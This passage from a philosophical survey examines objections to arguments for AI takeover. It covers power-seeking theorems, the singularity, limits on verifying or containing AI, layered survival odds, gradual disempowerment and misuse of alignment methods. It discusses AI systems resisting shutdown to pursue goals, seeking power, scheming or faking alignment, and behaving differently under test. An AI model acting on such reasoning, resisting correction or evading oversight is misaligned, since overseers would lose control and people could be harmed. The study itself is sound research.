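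Even a machine that reformed itself might not be safe. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a machine that discovers that pleasure is the only good and converts all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

So the equivocation charge weakens premise 2 as people commonly use it, because a mind able to reconsider its goals may not keep the ones it started with. It does not refute the argument. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that writers defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as though it showed that hostile AI is likely. Any argument that hostile AI is likely has to rest on premise 4, about training.

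### Intelligence or power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to avoid the concept of superintelligence. They argue that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people who use AI, and they think there is no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

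Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But for people to lose control, capable systems must first acquire power and then use it against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment researchers have given up on preventing the first step and so try to make powerful systems benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep power away from the systems by giving them access only to what a task requires, monitoring them, and building in fail-safes.

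*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid AI progress, answers the point about measurement with a parody. The parody comes from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), in which Garfinkel and colleagues used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. Size has no single scale either. A snake may be forty feet long but six inches wide, a hot-air balloon has a negative size if we go by weight, and a person standing on a train is, in a way, larger than the train. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The AI Futures Project thinks intelligence works the same way. Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

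The parody refutes the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. It is less effective against the comparison with people who use AI, since a person who drives a train does control something larger than herself. But that comparison assumes that the AI is working for the person. If the AI is misaligned, the two are no longer a team, and we cannot infer from their combined ability which would prevail. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people would have other AI systems and good safeguards to help them. The AI Futures Project accepts this claim about control for systems of roughly human ability but not for much stronger ones.

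Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will often get far ahead of people. A human working with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few real tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can achieve and people are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that there are limits but sees no reason to expect them at the human level. In forecasting, gifted amateurs overtook professional pundits, and teams with better methods then overtook the amateurs. The Project compares treating the current best as the limit to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. By the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best bots was statistically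 level with ten professional forecasters in a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus, after trailing badly the year before. For Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction to hold, bots must not go on to do meaningfully better than the professionals.

None of this refutes premise 1, which does not depend on a scale of intelligence. Carlsmith's version covers only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The essay does weaken the step from great capability to loss of control, but how much depends on how well the safeguards hold.

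### Counting options

Premise 3, that many different goals give an agent reason to gain power, has attracted the most technical work. To see the reasoning, suppose an AI system will end up with one of four outcomes. If it keeps running, it can choose A, B or C. If it lets its operators switch it off, it gets D. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each outcome a score drawn at random from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to score highest, so there is a three in four chance that the system must keep running to get its best outcome, even if it has no fear of death.

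In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains the best-known theorem of this kind, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They count the ways to assign a given set of scores to outcomes. With four different scores and four outcomes, there are 24 ways, and in 18 of them A, B or C gets the top score. Their theorem extends the idea to an agent that moves through a network of states and collects a reward in each. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures open from another, then at least as many reward assignments favour the first state as the second. A machine that has shut down stays shut down, so shutdown offers only one future and fewer assignments tend to favour it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that similar agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

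Thorstad's main complaint is that the takeover argument needs far more than the claim that power is useful to many agents. It must also show that they would pursue power, and that they would do so until humanity is permanently disempowered. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorem does not show that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity, because it defines power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in that sense.

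He also denies that counting possible goals tells us which ones a trained system will have. Suppose he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of shuffling the numbers would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Likewise, 18 of the 24 ways of scoring the four outcomes favour staying on, but that count doesn't show how likely training is to produce any particular scoring.

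Thorstad also objects that the same counting can be used to show that most machines would not seek power. He replaces the single outcome D with ten harmless ones, in which the machine retires to a place called Dreamland and counts sheep in ten different ways. The best of the thirteen outcomes is now in Dreamland ten times in thirteen, so most machines should retire. A defender can accept this, but then power-seeking is easy to prevent. Or she can reply that no sensible machine would care which sheep it counted. The second answer is surely better, but it means that the number of options matters only once we know something about what the machine wants, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

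These objections succeed against the theorem as a proof of takeover. They do not show that trained systems will have safe goals, and Thorstad's case for optimism on that point is weaker. He notes that the standard examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. He also told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but MIRI's worry is that a system might understand this perfectly well and still pursue something else. An answer to a hypothetical question cannot settle that, and what models do when they can act is better evidence.

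In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument what Thorstad denies. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia whose desires really are drawn at random, and asks what she would probably do if she were perfectly rational. In a one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. But he finds that she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

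Even odds between any two acts are consistent with the example with four outcomes. The system is as likely to prefer A to D as D to A, and the same is true of B and C. Staying on is the better choice three times in four because it gives the system three chances at an outcome it prefers to D. This is Gallow's bias towards having more choices later, and he argues that it need not lead to conquest. In Thorstad's summary of Gallow, disempowering people might even close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. If Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

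Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth trying to get. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try, given the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. The same consideration makes a large difference to the four outcomes. Suppose the system has to resist its operators in order to stay on, that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that a failed attempt earns the lowest possible score, 0. Let the scores of A, B, C and D be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Resisting is then worth *q* times the best score among A, B and C. D's score falls below any number *x* in the range with probability *x*, and the best of three such scores averages ¾. So the probability that the system resists is

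P(resist) = *q* × ¾

With an even chance of success, the system resists 37.5 per cent of the time instead of 75. If "keep running" makes *n* outcomes available, the ¾ becomes *n*/(*n* + 1), so no number of options can raise the probability of resistance above *q*, the chance of success. A system with a one-in-ten chance of success would resist at most one time in ten.

That result depends on spreading the scores evenly. An agent that finds almost every outcome nearly worthless has little to lose and would gamble more readily. In an online discussion, Gallow defended his random draw as the most natural one he could find and a charitable reading of the thesis, and he invited critics to propose a better one. They probably couldn't do so without saying something about how the agent acquired its goals.

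Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds some truth in premise 3. He measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to every outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, practically every agent that cares about anything will choose it. Survival usually keeps open the lotteries that death would offer and adds others, since an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died.

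Real choices, however, nearly always open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. For example, an agent facing the four outcomes might be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability ⅓. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability ½, leaving each of the others with probability ⅙.

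| Agent's goal | Expected score if it can rule out one outcome | Expected score if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome (scores 0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | ⅚ |
| Reach one wonderful outcome (scores 1, 0, 0, 0) | ⅓ | ½ |

An agent that would be satisfied with most outcomes wants the power to prevent the few it dislikes, while an agent that would be satisfied with only a few wants the power to bring those about. We cannot predict which kind of power an AI will choose unless we know which kind of agent we have built.

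Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. None of the agents he considers would rank any position above it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Premise 3 is therefore a good guide to how a system will behave if it has a real chance of dominating the world, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. It is a poor guide to a system with rivals of similar strength, because a bid for power would be risky. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would defer to anyone who spoke up, each has absolute power over the toppings. But he says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

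*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions the premise at a more basic level. It argues that any claim that some means promote many goals needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI is dangerous.

The critics have weakened premise 3 considerably without refuting it. It holds for some goals in some situations, but it no longer appears to hold for nearly any goal. Anyone who predicts a takeover therefore has to argue that training will produce those goals and that the system will face those situations.

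### Explosive growth

Whether any system gets near absolute power depends partly on how fast AI improves. The singularity hypothesis is that recursive self-improvement will quickly make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. A *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum sets out his reasons. The claim that growth will be exponential or faster for a sustained period is extraordinary, and it deserves very little credence without extraordinary evidence. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug and agricultural research have shown rapidly diminishing returns, and improvements in computer hardware are slowing. Even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds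 of self-improvement.

The point about compounding applies in both directions. Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes a year, and each doubling speeds up research but leaves harder problems for the next. If the speed-up slightly outweighs the difficulty, so that each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit into five years, until progress reaches some physical limit. If the difficulty slightly outweighs the speed-up, so that each doubling takes 25 per cent longer, the tenth doubling alone takes about seven and a half years. The sceptic must therefore show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The record of human drug research cannot show this, because better drugs do not increase the capacity to do drug research.

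*Rebooting the singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics on both theoretical and empirical grounds. The AI Futures Project rejects a different objection, Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that AI will take over AI research gradually instead of in one discontinuous leap. Its forecast contains no discontinuity, and it replies that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

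Thorstad's argument thus shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the hypothesis, and researchers can now try to meet that burden by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. If he is right, MIRI's version of premise 1 loses one of its supports, but Carlsmith's version does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Slower growth would matter more to premise 5, because it would give people more time to notice and respond to problems.

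### Are large models agents at all?

Everything so far has assumed that advanced AI systems will have goals and pursue them. Gallow grants this assumption to get on with his argument, but first he reasonably asks why clever technology should have goals when plenty of technology performs tasks for us without wanting anything.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that we should think of large models primarily as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. Writing and print did the same before them. They also compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense scattered information into something people can act on. A price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want. On this view, asking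 whether a language model will turn against us treats it too much like an agent with plans. The better questions are who gains and who loses from the new technology, and what institutions we need to manage it.

This is a persuasive description of a model that has only learned to continue text, but a model can also be part of a larger system that acts. Tarsney concedes that language models are not very agentic on their own, then describes how developers make agents out of them. A user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and a program carries it out, for example by placing orders or sending emails. The program reports the results back to the model, which revises the plan. Companies have a strong incentive to build such agents because agents can do work that would otherwise require paid staff, and many are already in use.

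Even if the model is a cultural technology, the system built around it may be an agent, so the cultural view does not refute the assumption of agency. It does cast doubt on the idea that such an agent would have alien goals, because a language agent receives its objective in ordinary words and interprets it using a vast record of what people mean by them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whom both Thorstad and Tarsney cite, argue for this reason that language agents are safer than systems trained purely by reinforcement. How reassuring this is depends on how developers train them further. The more developers reward a system simply for completing long tasks, the more it resembles the persistent problem-solver that MIRI has in mind.

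The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is not entirely reassuring either, because both have ruined many people without having minds or desires.

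## The objection that alignment cannot be guaranteed and would not be enough

Großmann makes three claims against relying on alignment to prevent an AI takeover. First, human values and intentions do not define a single, stable target. Second, even where developers choose a definite target, they cannot guarantee that a system will meet it in open-ended use. Third, a system that did meet it could still do serious harm through its interactions with other systems, people and institutions. The difficulty of choosing a target is familiar by now, but the second and third claims would apply even if everyone agreed on a rule as simple as "never delete a user's files without permission".

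### Why no checker works on every program

Suppose a programmer had a checker that could read any program's code and always tell correctly whether the program would ever break that rule. She could also use it to find out whether any program P, run on a given input, ever finishes. She would write a new program that runs P on that input where it cannot touch the user's files, then deletes the files if P finishes. The new program would break the rule if and only if P finishes, so checking it would give her the answer.

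Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, in every case, whether a given program will finish or run for ever. If such a program existed, somebody could write another that used it to test itself, then ran for ever if the answer was "it finishes" and stopped if the answer was "it runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong. So the perfect checker for deleted files cannot exist either. Changing the rule does not help, because Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

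In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this reasoning to containing a superintelligence. They assume that it could run any program a universal computer can run, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. To be sure of containing it, its guards would have to simulate what it would do, which is impossible in general. According to Großmann's summary of the version published in 2021, they show that no procedure can always decide, while such a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. Monitoring therefore has the same limit as checking the code in advance.

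These results are about arbitrary programs, but developers can choose which programs to run. A checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe. For example, it would easily approve a program with no instruction for deleting files. The theorems imply only that such a checker must reject some safe programs, so the practical question is whether it would reject the useful ones.

Ideally, a procedure for verifying alignment would be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system). Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure can be all three over an unlimited range of inputs, though any two are possible together.

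Agarwal concedes that undecidability does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. But checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P equals NP.

The rest of the argument concerns evidence. Suppose a system reads a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds some threshold, and that it counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who never tries a number in that band cannot tell them apart, and *n* tests always leave an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

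This is a good argument against certifying a system by testing alone, but it does not apply to a verifier who can inspect the system's internals. Anyone who reads the threshold off the system's settings can see that 0.04 is less than 0.05 without running any tests. In Agarwal's own experiment, a small network with 32 hidden units learned to output at least 0.5 for points in a square region. A method that calculates the limits of what each layer can output then certified up to 49 per cent of the region, an area containing infinitely many points. The method was inconclusive for larger areas because its estimates were loose, or perhaps because the network had real faults, not because there were too few tests. The difficulty of inspecting a system is therefore computational, and for a large language model it depends partly on how well researchers learn to interpret the model's internals.

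### Living with bounded risk

To certify a bridge, an engineer needs evidence about that bridge under loads she can estimate, not a method that works on every conceivable bridge. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and defends worst-case analysis only as the right standard for a general guarantee.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "Guaranteed Safe AI", which would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to give a numerical bound on risk. Großmann objects that the bound is only as reliable as the model of the world. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that, with enough objectives to agree on, alignment has a basic overhead that no amount of computing power can avoid. It also gives algorithms that achieve agreement, and recommends using fewer objectives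 and ranking them instead of trying to encode all human values.

A bounded risk can still be large. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. Großmann adds that failures may not stay rare, because a system that can copy itself could multiply a single failure, and competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

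Whether a thousand failures a day is tolerable depends on what they are. People can live with wrong dates and broken spreadsheet formulas. But if one failure in ten million is a catastrophe, a thousand failures a day will produce a catastrophe about every 27 years. That figure assumes failures happen independently, but copies of one model share its weaknesses, so an unusual situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail on the same day.

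Developers would also have to measure the failure rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million randomly chosen tests without a failure, because (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000 is about 0.05. Software can run that many. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that its impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to any small permitted error rate. Whatever that implies for a general procedure, three million tests without a failure are good evidence about average use.

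Benchmark scores are poor evidence of how a system will respond to a user looking for weak spots, or of how it will behave outside tests if it acts differently when it recognises one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues that safety researchers must bound the worst case, and that we learn less from a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent than from the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. Filters will not catch every attack either. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that, for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

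The bounded-risk reply therefore works for failures that people can survive and learn from, but less well for a takeover, after which, by premise 5, there may be no second attempt. The reply also raises a problem for the alignment-first view, because if nobody may build much more capable AI until alignment is solved, and "solved" means guaranteed in every situation, then nobody may ever build it. Defenders of a pause can reasonably ask for less, but they need to say how much evidence would be enough.

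### Alignment as one layer of four

When no single safeguard can be made perfect, industries usually install several. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. People might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, which is what alignment means here. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason. Alignment in this sense is a weak requirement. A system whose only goal was to study obscure mathematics would meet it, as would one that left Earth to explore space.

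To estimate the danger, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| Outlook | Technical barrier holds | Ban holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Alignment enthusiast | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
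| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Because the total risk is the product of each layer's chance of failing, halving any one of those chances halves the total. On this model, there is no reason to put alignment first unless it is the easiest layer to improve. Improving one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They do not suggest causing accidents, but they want safety advocates to be ready to push for a ban if one occurs.

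They give several reasons for doubting the alignment layer. Companies will build AI workers to advance their own interests against other firms', so the workers' goals will conflict with those of some people. A system that was indifferent to us would be useless, so laboratories would keep working until they had built one that was not indifferent. The other reasons are versions of premises 3 and 4, about power-seeking and the unreliability of training.

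In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that none of this shows that conflict would lead to destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but we would want to know about their weapons and the people in charge of them before concluding that they will destroy humanity. On power-seeking, Svarc makes much the same point as Thorstad, that an agent can find power useful without sacrificing everything else to get it. Svarc also finds the evidence against current methods rather weak. In one example, a model that had learned to evaluate algebraic expressions asked a needless question before answering. Half of the alignment failures on a list that Cappelen and colleagues cite predate RLHF. Svarc adds that if firms have reason to avoid building indifferent systems, they surely have a much stronger reason to avoid building murderous ones.

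In their response, Cappelen and colleagues concede that they have not proved alignment will fail, and say they meant only to show that the strong optimist's confidence in it is unjustified. They add that states deter one another because each can hurt the others, whereas people may have no way to hurt a far stronger machine. They also cite newer experiments in which models schemed or pretended to be aligned. The two sides are closer than they first appear. Svarc shows that the arguments do not make destruction likely, but the strong optimist needs alignment to have a nine-in-ten chance of success, and Svarc offers no positive argument for odds that good.

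The case against oversight again rests on the lack of a guarantee. Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to survive for thousands of years, and over that time small risks add up. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of disaster becomes 63 per cent over a thousand years if it stays constant, but if it halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues expect danger to keep overtaking safety from time to time, because researchers will treat each gain in safety as permission to build something more powerful. That is plausible, but it depends on choices that people could make differently.

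The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested a fifth way to survive, in which many superhuman systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. Cappelen and colleagues accept the addition. Suppose each system has a one in three chance of being aligned. If a single system dominates the world, humanity has a one in three chance of surviving. If many systems bargain and a third of them are aligned, humanity might be sure of keeping a third of the world's resources, which most people would prefer. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the systems fight instead of bargaining, or if aligning a system also weakens it.

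### When every part behaves well

All these layers protect people from systems that would destroy them. Großmann's claim about sufficiency also covers systems that do as they are told.

Suppose a planning authority invites comments on a new road. It usually receives about 500, but this time 50,000 residents each ask an AI assistant to write to it. Each assistant writes an honest letter giving its user's view. At ten minutes a letter, one official would need about five years to read them all. The authority counts the letters instead of reading them, so nobody notices the one from a resident who knows that the site floods. Each assistant has done what its user wanted, but together they have ruined the consultation that the users wanted to take part in.

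People could always have sent hundreds of comments, but as Großmann points out, drawing on work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, many institutions relied on this taking time and money. An assistant aligned with values in Gabriel's broad sense might consider the burden on the officials. But its letter adds only ten minutes to their work, and if it refused to write, its user would lose her say while her neighbours kept theirs. Changing a single assistant could not fix the problem, but the authority could, perhaps by choosing residents by lot for a hearing.

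Experiments with groups of AI agents also suggest that aligning individual models may not be enough. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues found that a tendency to conform can lead a population of agents to adopt the opposite of their default position. Großmann admits that none of these studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups may only have magnified existing flaws.

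A defender might say that if the outcome was bad, the assistants cannot have been aligned. Großmann answers that "misalignment" would then be a name for anything that goes wrong. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and language models later did great harm, we would have to call that system misaligned, although it did what everyone at the time would have wanted. Courts judge negligence by what a person could have known when she acted, and Großmann would judge alignment in the same way. This seems right, because defining alignment by its results would make it sufficient for safety, but nobody could tell whether a system was aligned until the results were known.

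Critics who treat AI as part of a sociotechnical system, made up of people, rules and machines, find the same pattern in ordinary uses of AI today. Großmann cites the example of predictive policing from a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues. In a simple version, two districts have equal crime, but last month the police recorded eleven offences in one and ten in the other. A program sends patrols to the district with more recorded crime. The police record the crime they are there to see, so the figures grow only in that district, and the program keeps sending patrols there. Ensign and colleagues show that such a loop can run out of control even if the records are accurate wherever the police go.

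Alignment researchers can accept this. Many would call the policing program an example of Russell's problem, in which an objective leaves something out. But a better objective would not help much unless the police also changed how they collect data, and police forces and city councils make that decision.

Researchers have studied cooperation among AI systems since at least 2020. Anthropic acknowledges that aligning individual agents does not ensure that they coordinate, and some researchers now treat the alignment of a collective as a separate problem. Großmann thinks this proves the objection right, because alignment then has to be established again at every level. It does prove that aligning individual systems is not sufficient, but not that it is unnecessary.

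### Losing influence without a takeover

The planning authority stopped listening to its residents, though no one intended it to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state could similarly stop responding to people, all at the same time, and that the loss of human influence could be permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work. They think we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society without it. In rich countries, anyone with a little money can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and the customer has money because somebody needs her work too. In the United States,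 consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour.

If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and with them their power as customers and strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens want. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Companies that profit from AI could also spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to use the state to protect their place in the economy. People might grow richer while their share of influence shrank or, in a harsher version, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

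No system in this scenario needs to seek power or disobey anyone. A manager's assistant may correctly warn her that replacing her staff contributes to the decline of human influence. But she is in the same position as the residents with their letters, because if only her firm keeps its staff, it loses and the decline continues.

The argument moves from most people losing influence to humanity losing it, and that step is doubtful. If wages fall to nothing, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. As long as their systems do what they want, the wishes of a few people still direct the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that some systems may in effect own themselves. But if the owners' systems stop serving them because nobody can oversee the work, that is an ordinary alignment failure.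 A better reply is that competition favours owners who let AI reinvest everything, because they will grow faster than owners who spend their profits on themselves. Most resources may eventually belong to businesses that serve no human purpose. How likely this is depends on how fierce the competition becomes and whether governments restrain it. Better alignment would help the owners keep control, but it would do little for anyone else.

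Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken political and economic structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while society changes around it. The objection is especially strong against the account of collapse, because a society that is falling apart may stop building chip factories and data centres.

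Slow risks also fit badly into the four layers of survival. Cappelen and colleagues say their model covers these risks because it spans thousands of years. But when the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggested that people might survive in lasting misery, Cappelen and colleagues answered that AI systems in control of humanity would presumably have to intend that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could happen without anyone intending it. Vredenburgh also pointed out that no single year of AI development adds enough risk to justify a ban under a precautionary rule. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year's development makes the next year's harder to stop, and that a sensible rule would take this into account.

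Safety researchers have acknowledged these risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human level, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, lists accumulative risks such as mass unemployment and enfeeblement alongside misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

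### Aligned with whom?

Alignment may increase the risk that people use AI to seize power. A would-be dictator cannot rely on a powerful system that ignores his wishes, but an intent-aligned system would carry out his plans. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines the claim that developers therefore face a dilemma, because misaligned AI might take over and aligned AI might help people do so.

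They conclude that the dilemma can be escaped. A system aligned with everyone whose interests matter would have nobody left to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not reliable enough for a long conspiracy. Much depends on whether it keeps the goals it was given or follows its operators' wishes as they change. Fixed goals are harder to misuse but may stop matching what people want.

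In practice, though, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques trade one risk for the other. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to pass on dangerous knowledge. Training it to be harmless makes this less likely, but a small amount of further training can undo the effect. Anyone with sufficient access can use RLHF to give a model different goals. Safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after a mistake, but whoever steals a corrigible system can alter it too.

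Alignment researchers recognise misuse as a danger, and developers train models to refuse harmful requests. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the field seldom recognises that its own methods may add to the danger. They cite the team behind Constitutional AI as an exception, because it admitted that its method would make pernicious systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would give more weight to measures that plausibly reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, such as slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm. They also recommend work on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when users try to trick it.

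In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that governments and companies are already misusing alignment methods, though they do not want alignment research to stop. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok, and Grok's tone soon changed. Since every form of alignment suppresses some outputs, Ball and Hackemann count as misuse only cases that violate recognised human rights or serve a powerful few at the expense of users who cannot see what is happening.

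Some of their examples owe little to that research. Chinese companies delete training documents that contain forbidden keywords, a method censors would surely have thought of anyway. Western models also give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available text in it has already been censored.

The charge is more convincing when applied to robustness. A dissident trying to get a model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may use the same tricks as a criminal seeking instructions for a bomb. Every improvement that stops the criminal also helps a government that controls the developer to stop the dissident. So the robustness work that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend against misuse by users strengthens whoever trains the model, and whether it makes people safer depends on who that developer is.

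Ball and Hackemann propose public education, competition between models, and audits that would let outsiders verify what a model is aligned with. Such an audit could leave the same untested gap as in Agarwal's example, because an auditor who can only question a model may never ask about the one subject on which its developer trained it to mislead. She would need to see the weights and the training data, which a developer with something to hide has strong reason to withhold.

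## The objection that people's values and habits change as they use AI

People's preferences change over time, and an assistant that someone talks to every day may be one of the causes. Even an honest developer with a well-chosen target therefore has to decide which version of the user to align the system with. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her some. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her earlier self.

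Better measurement would not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has full information about what the user wants at every moment and how its actions would change those wants, and still find no clear answer to which version of Alice it should please. Many researchers do not address the question. About half the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed seemed to treat values as static, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most methods of training and evaluating language models do not allow for changing preferences, although a person's goals can change a great deal over months of use.

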